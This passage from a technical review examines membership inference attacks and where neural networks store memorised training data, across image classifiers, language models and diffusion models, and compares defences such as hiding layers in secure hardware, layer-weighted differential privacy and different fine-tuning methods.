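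Suppose layers 1 and 2 come from a network trained on other photographs and stay frozen while the later layers are trained on a new set. The activations of layers 1 and 2 for the photograph of the cat in long grass are then the same whether or not the new set includes it. An attacker who sees only these activations can't learn from them whether the photograph was included, but the network's output may still reveal it. An attacker who also has the weights of the later layers can compute that output from the activations.

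Late activations can therefore contain information about membership that early activations lack. But late layers can also remove a trace that earlier layers left. Late layers do not always leak more, so the layers have to be compared in each network. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) mentions an experiment by DeAlcala and colleagues in which layers near the input worked noticeably better.

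### When the loss is enough

Even if hidden layers contain information about membership, the loss may make it redundant. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible attack needs nothing from inside the network except what the loss reveals, provided that training behaves in a particular way. They assumed that the probability of ending up with a given set of weights is

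probability of the weights ∝ exp(−total training loss ÷ *T*)

The constant *T*, called the temperature, controls how random training is. At a low temperature, training strongly favours weights with a low loss. Two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely, however much they differ in other ways.

To test whether a record is a member, the attacker compares how likely the network's weights would be with and without it in the training set. The losses on all the other records appear in both probabilities and cancel. Taking the logarithm of the ratio leaves

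score = (*τ* − loss on the record) ÷ *T*

Here *τ* is roughly the typical loss on the record for networks trained without it. If half of the candidate records are members and the attacker knows the other training records, the probability of membership is σ(score), where σ is the same function as in Leino and Fredrikson's attack. An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to average over the possible training sets.

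Suppose *T* is 0.1 and the network has a loss of 0.05 on both the ship and the cat in long grass. The ship is easy for other networks to classify, so its *τ* is only 0.06. Its score is then 0.1 and its probability of membership is 0.52, so the low loss is almost no evidence that the network was trained on it. If the cat's *τ* is 0.45, its score is 4 and its probability is 0.98, so the same loss is strong evidence that the network was trained on the cat.

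The attacker therefore needs a good value of *τ* for each record, and the output of a single network does not provide one. Sablayrolles and colleagues estimated these values for a small CIFAR-10 network by training 30 others. Their attack was 77.6% accurate on average, compared with 77.1% when they used the same threshold for every image.

Weights can help to make up for a poor loss threshold. In a simpler experiment, Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen network and a second classifier on separate data. They then checked whether the first classifier's weights differed from the second's in the direction that training on the record would have moved them. With 400 training images, this attack was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a single threshold on the loss. With 6,000 images, the accuracies were 51.8% and 51.0%. The method does not work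 directly on deep networks, because two networks can give the same answers with their units in a different order.

The theorem is consistent with the finding that adding earlier layers to Nasr's attack barely improved it. The theorem is still influential. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites it as one reason to focus on black-box attacks.

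### Why weights can still reveal more

Suri and colleagues object that the assumption about training does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. It estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and in practice its steps do not shrink to zero. The weights keep fluctuating around a minimum of the loss, and the fluctuations depend on how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so two sets of weights with the same training loss may not be equally likely.

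Under their more realistic description of training, the best attack also uses the quantity

*H*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the record's gradient and *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the loss. This quantity estimates how far, and in which direction, training on the record would move the weights. One term in the attack's score measures the size of the movement. Another measures how well its direction matches the combined effect of the other training records. An attacker needs the weights to calculate either.

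The attack clearly beat LiRA, the strong output-based attack, on Purchase100. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for LiRA and 0.53 for an attack that used only the loss. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 7.5% of members and LiRA found 1.0%. It was slightly better than LiRA on pictures of clothing, but slightly worse at detecting which handwritten digits were used to train a classifier to tell odd numbers from even ones.

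On a smaller version of Purchase100, Suri and colleagues tested the terms separately at the same false positive rate. Using only the size of the movement, they identified 0.09% of members, no better than guessing. Using only the match in direction, they identified 0.70%. Combining the two raised this to 16.65%, and adding the loss raised it to 19.00%. Gradient norms therefore leave out much of the information about membership that gradients contain.

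The comparison with LiRA is not entirely fair, because the new attack has access to every training record except the one it is testing. Without those records, it did much worse. Suri and colleagues therefore gave a loss-based attack the same access, and it reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for their own attack. This suggests that access to the weights accounts for some of the gain. The networks were very small, with at most 32 hidden units in these main comparisons, because calculating the Hessian requires a lot of compute.

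The theory may not hold for outliers, where memorisation matters most. It assumes that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest loss that training approaches. Suri and colleagues expect this to be true for ordinary records in a large dataset, but not necessarily for outliers such as the cat in long grass. They also leave open how much the best white-box attack gains over the best black-box attack. Their score does not identify the layers responsible, because the Hessian links weights in different layers.

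### Traces throughout the network

The theory behind *ImpMIA* gives a reason to expect traces of training records in every layer. It describes what happens when training continues in very small steps after a network classifies all its training images correctly. Apart from their overall scale, the weights then approach a solution of the form

weights = *λ*₁*g*₁ + *λ*₂*g*₂ + …

Here *g*₁ is the gradient of the first image's margin, which is the score of its labelled class minus the highest other score. The coefficient *λ*₁ is never negative, and is positive only if the first image is among those with the smallest margin, the images that the network only just classifies correctly.

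The equation holds for every weight, so an image has the same coefficient in all layers. In a simple ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles every margin. This implies that each image contributes *λ* times its margin to the squared norm of a layer's weights, the same amount in every layer. By this measure, late layers do not store a larger share of a training image than early layers.

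Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, but Golbari and colleagues found it accurate enough for an attack. They take a large pool of candidate images and find the coefficients that best reproduce the network's weights. Images with large coefficients are probably members. To save memory, they solve the problem separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights and average the results. Averaging also makes the attack more accurate, because a non-member may get a large coefficient in one block by chance but is unlikely to get one in many.

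The attack on the weights works best when the pool contains the whole training set. When the attacker did not know how the network had been trained and the pool included images from other collections, the attack found 2.76% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.55% for LiRA. LiRA did better when it had the information it needs, finding 7.59% of members on CINIC-10, compared with 3.67% for the attack on the weights.

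## Language models and image generators

A language model's readout gives a probability for the next token (a word or word fragment) to each entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Training uses no class labels, and the model can memorise a whole paragraph, one token at a time.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The attention layer in each block consists of several heads, each of which computes how much to draw on each earlier token. A block adds its output to the representation it receives:

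new representation = old representation + output of the block

The representation that reaches the readout is the starting representation plus the outputs of all the blocks. If layer 3 adds something that favours "milk" after "crying over spilt", that contribution can stay in the sum until the readout uses it. Researchers can apply the readout to the sum after any layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, a technique called the logit lens.

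Researchers have looked for three kinds of memorised material in these models: wrong labels, facts and fixed phrases, and passages that a model can continue word for word. Leave-one-out training requires far too much computation for large language models. Most studies instead give the model the opening of a training passage, have it generate the most probable token at each step, and count the passage as memorised if the next 32 to 50 tokens match the original exactly.

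### Wrong labels in text classifiers

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* is the closest match to the image experiments. It fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the training labels wrong. The researchers first checked their methods for locating memorisation by letting the wrong labels change only two chosen layers. Retraining layers, or swapping them with those of a network trained on correct labels, nearly always identified the chosen layers. Gradients and probes ranked one of the two first only slightly more than 60% of the time, which is a reason to be careful with gradient evidence in general.

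When all the layers could change, no single layer was essential. In most combinations of model and task, replacing any one layer removed less than 15% of the memorised labels. In two tasks examined in detail, removing all the memorised labels required replacing seven to ten consecutive layers. Early layers contributed more to memorisation overall, the reverse of the usual account for images. This was clearest in tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while topic classification relied more on later layers. In general, the better a model did on new examples of a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorisation.

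To see why, the researchers tracked where mislabelled examples fell on a line between the average representations of two classes. The examples moved gradually from their true class to the assigned one, starting in the first layers. In every task, replacing the first six layers with clean ones kept the examples from reaching the assigned class. Replacing the last six did so in only a few tasks, presumably because the examples had already moved too far by then. Changing early layers may therefore work better because it acts before the shift has built up, which need not mean that those layers store more.

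### Idioms and facts

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) collects 814 idioms whose last word is hard to guess from the others, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". A model that completes one correctly has probably memorised it. The paper applies the logit lens to two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, a model that fills in missing words.

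The models recalled memorised idioms in two phases. In the early layers, the correct word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top of the vocabulary, while its probability stayed close to zero. The later layers then raised that probability steeply, to more than 0.6. On Wikipedia text and on idioms that the models got wrong, the phases were less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2. The same two phases appeared when the models correctly completed facts, such as the native language of the actor Jean Marais.

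Haviv and colleagues conclude that the early layers store and retrieve the memorised word. Their best evidence is that switching off units in early fully connected layers damaged recall, whereas switching off units in late ones did not. But "early" covers a lot of the network, since the word kept rising in the ranking until layer 20 of 36 in the larger GPT-2 model. The difference in final probability also partly reflects how they sorted the idioms, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to their predictions when those predictions are correct.

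*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* reviews other studies of where models store facts, which variously favour lower, middle and final layers. It also cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that researchers can edit a fact just as successfully in layers where localisation methods did not place it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Passages recalled word for word

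In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They found that the model continued 442 of 13,450 training paragraphs perfectly for 50 tokens, and compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it matched at most ten tokens.

"Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models" reports that memorised paragraphs had a distinctive gradient pattern in the lower layers, but it is inconsistent about the direction. These gradients are larger than those of other paragraphs according to the abstract, but smaller according to a figure caption. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers calculated which weights would most reduce recall of the memorised paragraphs without changing the model's output on other paragraphs, then fine-tuned only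 the top 0.1%. This erased the memorised paragraphs at least as well as fine-tuning every weight and did less damage to the other paragraphs. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work.

One attention head in the second layer drew mostly on rare, distinctive tokens, and recall often depended on them. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" shortened the matching continuation by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. The head may work like an index that uses unusual words to identify the passage, in which case the text itself could be stored elsewhere.

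Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget!*, followed memorisation through the training of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They split the effect of a weight update on a passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the passage's gradient and the update. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.1, an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.07, while an alignment of 0.18 lowers it by 0.036.

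These two alignments are close to those found when Pythia-1B, a version with about a billion weights, trained on a passage itself. Average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data, about 0.25 for memorised passages with fewer copies, and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Sensitivity and alignment were highest in the lower layers.

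Most of the forgetting also happened in the lower layers. Updates from other text counteracted the memorisation of frequently repeated passages, especially in the first four layers, so the model needed further copies to restore it. Memorised passages with few copies were affected much less. The model thus both learned and lost particular passages in its early layers, which are sometimes thought to retain little about individual examples because they learn features that many examples share.

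Eichin and colleagues then set the most influential weights to zero. Zeroing a tiny fraction of the model's weights stopped nearly all word-for-word recall, with little effect on the loss for other passages. Most of these weights were in attention layers, and in models of up to a billion weights, changing a single head had the same effect. A head that affects dozens of unrelated passages is more plausibly a shared step in recall than the place where the model stores them all. The study used only 32 passages per group, and the researchers simulated the training updates because the original optimiser records were unavailable.

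Memorisation also began early in training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, Pythia-1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, nearly twice the share for the other passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Pythia seems to have learned grammar while it was memorising passages, whereas the networks in the image experiments learned the true classes before they memorised wrong labels.

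### Loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorised text from much later layers. Their method, which Bernstein and colleagues adapted for image classifiers, keeps the directions in a layer's weights that matter to many inputs and removes those that matter to few.

To find these directions, they recorded the activations entering a layer's weights and the gradients coming back from its output. They broke each set into its main directions of variation and estimated the curvature for every pair:

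curvature of a pair ≈ strength of the gradient direction × strength of the activation direction

Suppose the gradient directions have strengths 4 and 0.5, and the activation directions have strengths 3 and 0.2. Multiplying each gradient strength by each activation strength gives 12, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 14.4. Starting with the largest product, the method keeps pairs of directions until they account for a chosen share of the total. If that share is 60%, it keeps only the first pair.

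A memorised passage has high curvature when measured alone, because small changes to certain weights spoil it. But those weights differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts. The researchers could therefore remove memorised text without first listing it, although they used examples of it to decide which layers to edit.

In one experiment, editing layers 23 to 25 of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, reduced the share of memorised passages that it reproduced exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After a competing method that had trained on a list of memorised passages was applied, the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 (lower is better).

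Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |

In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rarer types of fact more than common ones. The directions it removed were evidently useful for more than reciting text, so the edit did not isolate a separate store of memorised passages.

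A search for the edit that best suppressed memorisation while preserving other abilities led to the choice of layers 23 to 25. Changing these layers can stop recall, but the earlier layers may still contain the information that starts it. In a 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, editing the first and last layers together worked best. This reduced the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the network then classified 66.5% of the mislabelled images correctly.

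### How far the studies agree

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families. Using the logit lens, they found that the probability of the correct token rose gradually in the early layers and sharply in the late ones. This happened for both memorised and unmemorised text, so the late rise mostly reflects how these models produce output in general. However, memorised tokens reached much higher probabilities in the later layers, often above 0.5.

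They also added random noise after the first layer. Later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less successfully for memorised passages. They hypothesise from these results that the early layers set up the recall of a passage and the late layers turn it into output probabilities. The noise experiment does not show which layers contain the text.

When Chen and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time, the heads that mattered for memorisation in most kinds of text were concentrated in the early and middle layers of the two models they examined most closely. OLMo2-13B also had some in later layers, while Pythia-12B had progressively fewer there. (The printed formula for a head's importance counts the tokens that stay the same when the head is disabled. This would reverse the ranking, so it is presumably a misprint.) Models of different sizes within a family had similar patterns,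 but the patterns differed between families, which the researchers attribute to how each family was trained.

| Study | Memorised material | Main tests | Layers that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* | Wrong labels | Swapping and retraining layers | Many, with more weight on early ones |
| Haviv and colleagues | Idioms and facts | Logit lens, switching off units | Early layers select the word, late ones raise its probability |
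| Stoehr and colleagues | Passages | Gradients, fine-tuning a few weights | Lower layers, especially one head |
| Eichin and colleagues | Passages | Gradients during training, removing weights | Lower layers |
| Merullo and colleagues | Passages and quotations | Removing low-curvature directions | Layers 23 to 25 of 32 |
| Chen and colleagues | Passages | Logit lens, noise, disabling heads | Early and middle, varying by family |

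The type of material cannot explain all the disagreement, because Eichin's and Merullo's teams both studied word-for-word recall. Eichin's team found the weights it needed to edit mostly in early attention layers, while Merullo's team edited fully connected layers much later in a different model. Both results can be right if recall passes through several stages, since breaking any stage would stop it. One could test this by applying each edit to the same model and checking whether it loses the same passages.

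### Date and style can imitate membership

Membership is harder to study in language models than in image classifiers because it is difficult to find non-members that are comparable to the members. The training data may include much of the public web, so researchers often use documents written after it was collected as non-members. The WikiMIA benchmarks, for example, separate members from non-members by date. A classifier could then do well without using the language model, by learning that articles about recent events are non-members. It could also rely on differences in style if, for instance, the members are edited articles and the non-members are forum posts.

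To check for this, researchers train a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses word counts and other surface features of the same documents and has no access to the language model. If this classifier separates the two groups as well as the attack does, the attack's success is not evidence that the model reveals membership.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, fitted linear probes to every layer of Qwen2-7B. On a version of WikiMIA, the AUC (0.5 for guessing) rose sharply in the early layers and peaked at 0.78 around layer 20 of 28, well above the text-only baseline. As a further check, they also fitted probes to shuffled membership labels.

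A probe could beat the word-count baseline without detecting membership, because a language model's representations contain far more about a text than word counts do. For example, the probe might recognise from context that an event is recent even when no single word indicates this. An attack on the model's outputs had an AUC of only 0.506 on the same benchmark, which could mean that the hidden layers contain membership information that is not detectable in the outputs, or that the probe has learned to tell dates apart. Fitting the same probe to a similar model that had not trained on the member articles would help to distinguish these explanations.

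The scores were much lower for Tulu3, a model with public post-training data. The members came from Aya and WildChat, two sets of instructions and conversations used in its later training, and the non-members were held-out examples from the same sets. Membership was slightly easier to detect at the second-to-last layer than in the middle layers, with the AUC rising from 0.543 to 0.553 for Aya and from 0.57 to 0.605 for WildChat. Both scores fell at the final layer, which Skean and colleagues found to be too specialised for many other uses as well.

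### Decodable and used information

A probe can find information that the model itself does not use. Dai and colleagues therefore measured how well each layer predicts the correct next token in two ways, once with a newly trained linear probe and once with the model's own readout. They compared both with a baseline that knows only how common each token is:

decodable information = loss of the baseline − loss of the probe

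used information = loss of the baseline − loss of the model's readout

If the baseline has a loss of 6, the probe 4 and the readout 5, the layer has 2 units of decodable information and 1 unit of used information. Both quantities measure next-token prediction, so the researchers looked for membership by comparing how they changed for members and non-members. If further training raises used information by 0.10 for members and 0.04 for non-members, the difference of 0.06 is the effect specific to members.

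In the original model, decodable information was already positive in the early layers and levelled off with depth. Used information started worse than the baseline and caught up in later layers. Late layers seem to put information from earlier layers into a form that the readout can use. In the idiom experiments, a word's low probability in an early layer may therefore partly reflect a readout that does not fit that layer's representations.

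The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B on competition mathematics problems from the AIME and Olympia Math collections. With ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions, both kinds of information increased more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with repeated training. The samples were small, with 16 members and 16 non-members per run for AIME and 32 of each for Olympia Math.

Another attack uses reinforcement learning to train the model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the text being tested. This reduced used information for both members (texts the model was trained on) and non-members, by as much as 0.83, but the reduction was smaller for members. In the stronger version of the attack, the difference between members and non-members at the final layer was 0.18 for AIME and 0.20 for Olympia Math. Decodable information showed no comparable difference. The attack seems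 to make existing traces of membership easier to read from the output, without adding much to what the representations contain.

To find where this effect arises, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the original and attacked models on the same text and exchanged their activations at one layer. If the effect has already formed by that layer, putting the attacked model's activations into the original should reproduce it, and the reverse exchange should remove it. At layer 8, the effect had not yet formed in either collection. By layer 20 of 32, it had formed for Olympia Math, but the AIME result was too uncertain to tell. The attack therefore produces its signal in the intermediate layers, at least for Olympia Math. The experiment did not test where ordinary training leaves a signal.

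Attacks based on a model's loss can barely detect some kinds of training. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B with rewards for correct final answers on 640 problems, including 64 member problems. An attack using the loss on the reference solutions had an AUC of 0.494, compared with 0.908 after two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. Yet the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The training had therefore affected members differently, but not in their loss on the reference solutions.

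### Attention patterns

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention patterns, instead of the running representation, to infer whether a text was in the training data. The attack is based on the idea that a model distributes its attention less evenly over text it has trained on. In OPT-6.7B, attention was slightly more concentrated for training text than for other text, and the difference was clearer in deeper layers.

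Their direct comparison of layers gives less support to the claim that late layers reveal more. Using biomedical articles, they trained attack classifiers on attention patterns from single layers, groups of layers and all 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B. Every layer helped show whether an article was in the training data, and using all of them worked best. Deeper layers can show a larger average difference, but earlier layers are also useful.

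On 32-token texts from WikiMIA, the attack identified 87.9% of the members of LLaMA-13B's training data at a 1% false positive rate. But these members and non-members differ in date, which could explain the high figure. Outperforming the attacks it was compared with doesn't rule this out, because they all use the model's outputs. On the MIMIR benchmark, the AUC of the better version of the attack ranged from 0.66 to 0.71 for general web text but was at least 0.99 for computer code. Removing duplicates from the training data barely changed the results. This could mean that the attack detects passages the model has seen only once, or that it partly detects differences between the texts themselves.

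### Image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of such models, cross-attention layers add information from the words of the prompt to the image representation. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then uses the difference to bring the image closer to the prompt.

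Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, used this pair of predictions to measure how strongly the prompt affects each head:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the head's attention with and without the prompt

For prompts that make the model reproduce a training image, a few attention heads had unusually high scores, mainly in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers. Scores were more even for other prompts. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in each of those four layers greatly reduced copying. Weakening random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

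The researchers then removed the prompt's contribution to the activations of the highest-scoring heads in different groups of layers. In the table, copying is how similar the generated image is to the training image, and prompt match is how well the generated image fits the prompt.

| Layers changed | Copying, version 1.4 | Prompt match, version 1.4 | Copying, version 2.0 | Prompt match, version 2.0 |
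|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 8 to 11 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 12 to 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 4 to 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The first four layers had the largest effect relative to their number, and changing them harmed the prompt match less than changing the other 12 did. But the title's claim is too strong, because changing only layers 4 to 15 still reduced copying by 58% in version 1.4 and 41% in version 2.0. Changing only the first four layers reduced copying by 69% in version 1.4. The 58% and 69% reductions add up to more than 100%, so some of the copying in that version must depend on both groups.

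These heads connect the prompt to the image, so weakening them may stop the prompt from triggering a memorised image whose details are stored elsewhere in the network. The experiments changed only cross-attention. Layer order also means less here than in a classifier, because Lian and colleagues ran the whole network 50 times for each image. After the first run, even the earliest layers processed an image that the late layers had helped to produce.

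## Protecting, training or deleting only some layers

If late layers held all of a network's private information, hiding those layers would stop attackers, and resetting them would delete somebody's data. Researchers have tried both, and have also compared training only the last layer with training other parts of a network.

### Hiding the last layer in secure hardware

An app that runs a network on a phone gives the phone's owner white-box access to the network. Many phone processors have a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that other software on the phone cannot read, but it is usually too small for a whole network. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used a test board with 16 megabytes of protected memory. It put only the last layers there and ran the rest in ordinary memory.

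They attacked the networks with Nasr's white-box method and measured precision, the share of records flagged as members that were in the training data. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing gives 50%. Hiding only the last layer reduced precision from 84.7% to 51.1% for an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, and from 88.3% to 50.6% for a 110-layer ResNet. Hiding early layers instead made no significant difference.

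The attack probably missed a good deal of membership information, so this result is weaker support for the claim about membership than it looks. Nasr and colleagues attacked an AlexNet with almost the same accuracy as Mo and colleagues' and were right 74.1% of the time using only the second-to-last layer's activations, which stay visible when the last layer is hidden. An attacker could also use the network's answers, which the phone has to show. Mo and colleagues' AlexNet classified 97.0% of its training images correctly but only 43.9% of new ones. Guessing "member" whenever the answer is correct would therefore give a precision of 97.0 ÷ (97.0 + 43.9), or 69%, without reading any layer.

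*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that works even when some layers are hidden. The attacker downloads a public network of the same design and copies the victim's visible layers into it, keeping the public version of the hidden ones. The attacker then runs a small number of images through the app, trains the copy to give the same labels as the app, and uses the copy's probabilities to guess which images the original network was trained on.

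For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this attack was 81.1% accurate with the last layer hidden and 82.75% accurate with nothing hidden. Protection was better in most other cases. These are the averages over three networks and four datasets:

| Hidden layers | Attack accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 0.39 |
| First four | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Last one | 63.9% | 0.28 |

Hiding one late layer reduced the attacker's advantage more than hiding four early ones, but still by less than a third. Maini and colleagues' retraining test suggests that this is because the other layers often contain enough information to rebuild the readout, even for memorised labels.

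Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a network's computation the phone would have to hide to stop the attack. It was 17% on average when starting from the output and 68% when starting from the input. This again favours protecting late layers, though size may matter as well as position, because the last quarter of the computation in ResNet-18 uses about three quarters of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness on training every layer with private data before deciding which layers to hide. Their own method, TEESlice, starts with a frozen public network, adds small trainable pieces at various depths and hides all of them. The attack then did no better than guessing in any of the 12 cases, and the hidden part needed only about 5% of the computation. The app's answers could still reveal which examples were in the training data, as they could with AlexNet. An older method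 keeps all the private information in the last layer by training only a new last layer on top of a frozen public network, but accuracy fell by 34% on average when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

### Giving risky layers more protection

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained network. For every possible set of training outcomes, it requires

P(outcome, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, trained without it) + δ

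and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, it first clips each example's gradient, scaling it down to norm *C* if its norm exceeds that limit. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*. Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides much of that contribution.

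DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although some layers reveal membership more than others. Meng and colleagues therefore developed LM-DP-SGD, which gives each layer *l* its own weighting *wₗ*. After clipping, the norm of that layer's part of the gradient is

min(*C*, norm of the whole gradient) × *wₗ*

The squares of the weightings add up to one, so an example's total contribution still cannot exceed *C*, and the overall privacy guarantee is the same as for DP-SGD. A lower weighting makes a layer's gradient smaller relative to the noise, which protects that layer better.

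To choose the weightings, Meng and colleagues train a similar network on public data, attack each of its layers and record the error rates. At each step of private training, they multiply each layer's usual share of the gradient by that layer's error rate raised to a power *r*. They then rescale the results so that their squares add up to one.

Suppose an early and a late layer have gradients with norms of 3 and 4, so the whole gradient's norm is 5. With *C* = 2, ordinary clipping reduces them to 1.2 and 1.6. If the attack is wrong 45% of the time on the early layer and 30% on the late one, and *r* is 2, the products are 3 × 0.45² = 0.61 and 4 × 0.30² = 0.36. Rescaling gives weightings of 0.86 and 0.51, so the layers contribute 1.72 and 1.02, and the late layer learns less from each example than it would under ordinary clipping, while the early layer learns more.

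The table shows the accuracy of attacks on the activations of the first layer and of the most exposed layer tested:

| Network and images | First layer, DP-SGD | First layer, LM-DP-SGD | Most exposed layer, no protection | Most exposed layer, DP-SGD | Most exposed layer, LM-DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer network, MNIST | 67.2% | 68.3% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 57.0% | 59.0% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
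| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 52.5% | 66.1% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 57.1% | 60.6% | 72.4% | 68.5% | 65.6% |

Attack accuracy on the most exposed layer was 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points lower with LM-DP-SGD than with DP-SGD, but it was higher on the first layer. Averaged over all the layers tested, it changed by less than half a point. The method therefore mostly evened out the leakage between layers, which is useful if an attacker can choose which layer to read. Accuracy on new images stayed within 2% of the best competing method.

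Attack accuracy remained well above 50% even though every network had a formal privacy guarantee. Three of the four networks used ε = 8, for which e^ε is about 3,000, so the guarantee alone rules out very little. The attack results are therefore a better guide to how well these networks were protected.

### Fine-tuning only the output head

Companies often adapt a public language model to their own private text. The simple method that needs the least compute is to train only the readout, usually called the head. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, compared this with training other parts of GPT-2, which has 12 transformer blocks. They also tested adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model.

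Their attack compares a text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original GPT-2. A large increase suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of Wikipedia fine-tuning texts that the attack identified at a false positive rate of at most 10%. Mireshghallah and colleagues chose model versions with similar perplexity on new text.

| Part trained | Weights trained | Perplexity | Members found |
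|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 38.6 million | 23.9 | 81.6% |
| Block 1 | 7.1 million | 24.4 | 22.2% |
| Block 5 | 7.1 million | 23.4 | 22.6% |
| Block 8 | 7.1 million | 23.4 | 20.8% |
| Block 12 | 7.1 million | 24.1 | 21.3% |
| Large adapters | 7.1 million | 23.6 | 16.8% |
| Small adapters | 0.9 million | 21.8 | 15.2% |
| Whole model | 124.4 million | 23.1 | 19.2% |

The head leaked about four times as much as any other part, but leakage showed no trend from block 1 to block 12. In a further test with the head frozen, training blocks 7 to 12 gave a better balance between perplexity and leakage than training blocks 1 to 6, so the results link high leakage to the head rather than to late layers in general.

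Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the head's many weights and its position next to the prediction both contribute to the leakage. Training the whole model changes three times as many weights and leaks far less, so the number of weights cannot be the only reason. The effect of position is also hard to isolate, because GPT-2 by default uses the same 38.6 million weights in the head and in the table that gives each input token its starting representation. Training "only the head" may therefore change the model's first step as well as its last.

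A test of extraction gave a less clear ranking. The researchers inserted 50 copies of the phrase "the secret number is 940955" into the training text and measured how highly the model ranked it among phrases with other numbers. Fine-tuning only the head made the secret easier to extract than full fine-tuning did on all three datasets, but on two of them the large adapters made it easier still.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared training the head with LoRA, a widely used method that adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers. In LLaMA2-7B, training the head leaked more than LoRA in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. On Wikipedia text, for example, an attack based on the loss had an AUC of 0.89 when the head was trained and 0.79 with LoRA.

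But the same study found that full fine-tuning leaked more than training the head, the reverse of the 2022 result. In the largest GPT-2 model, the AUC was 0.99 for full fine-tuning and 0.63 for the head. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues trained both for five epochs, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues compared models with similar perplexity. Full fine-tuning learns faster, so it can memorise more per epoch and still leak less at a given level of performance. Anyone choosing a method for private data would usually care more about leakage at a given level of performance than after a given number of epochs.

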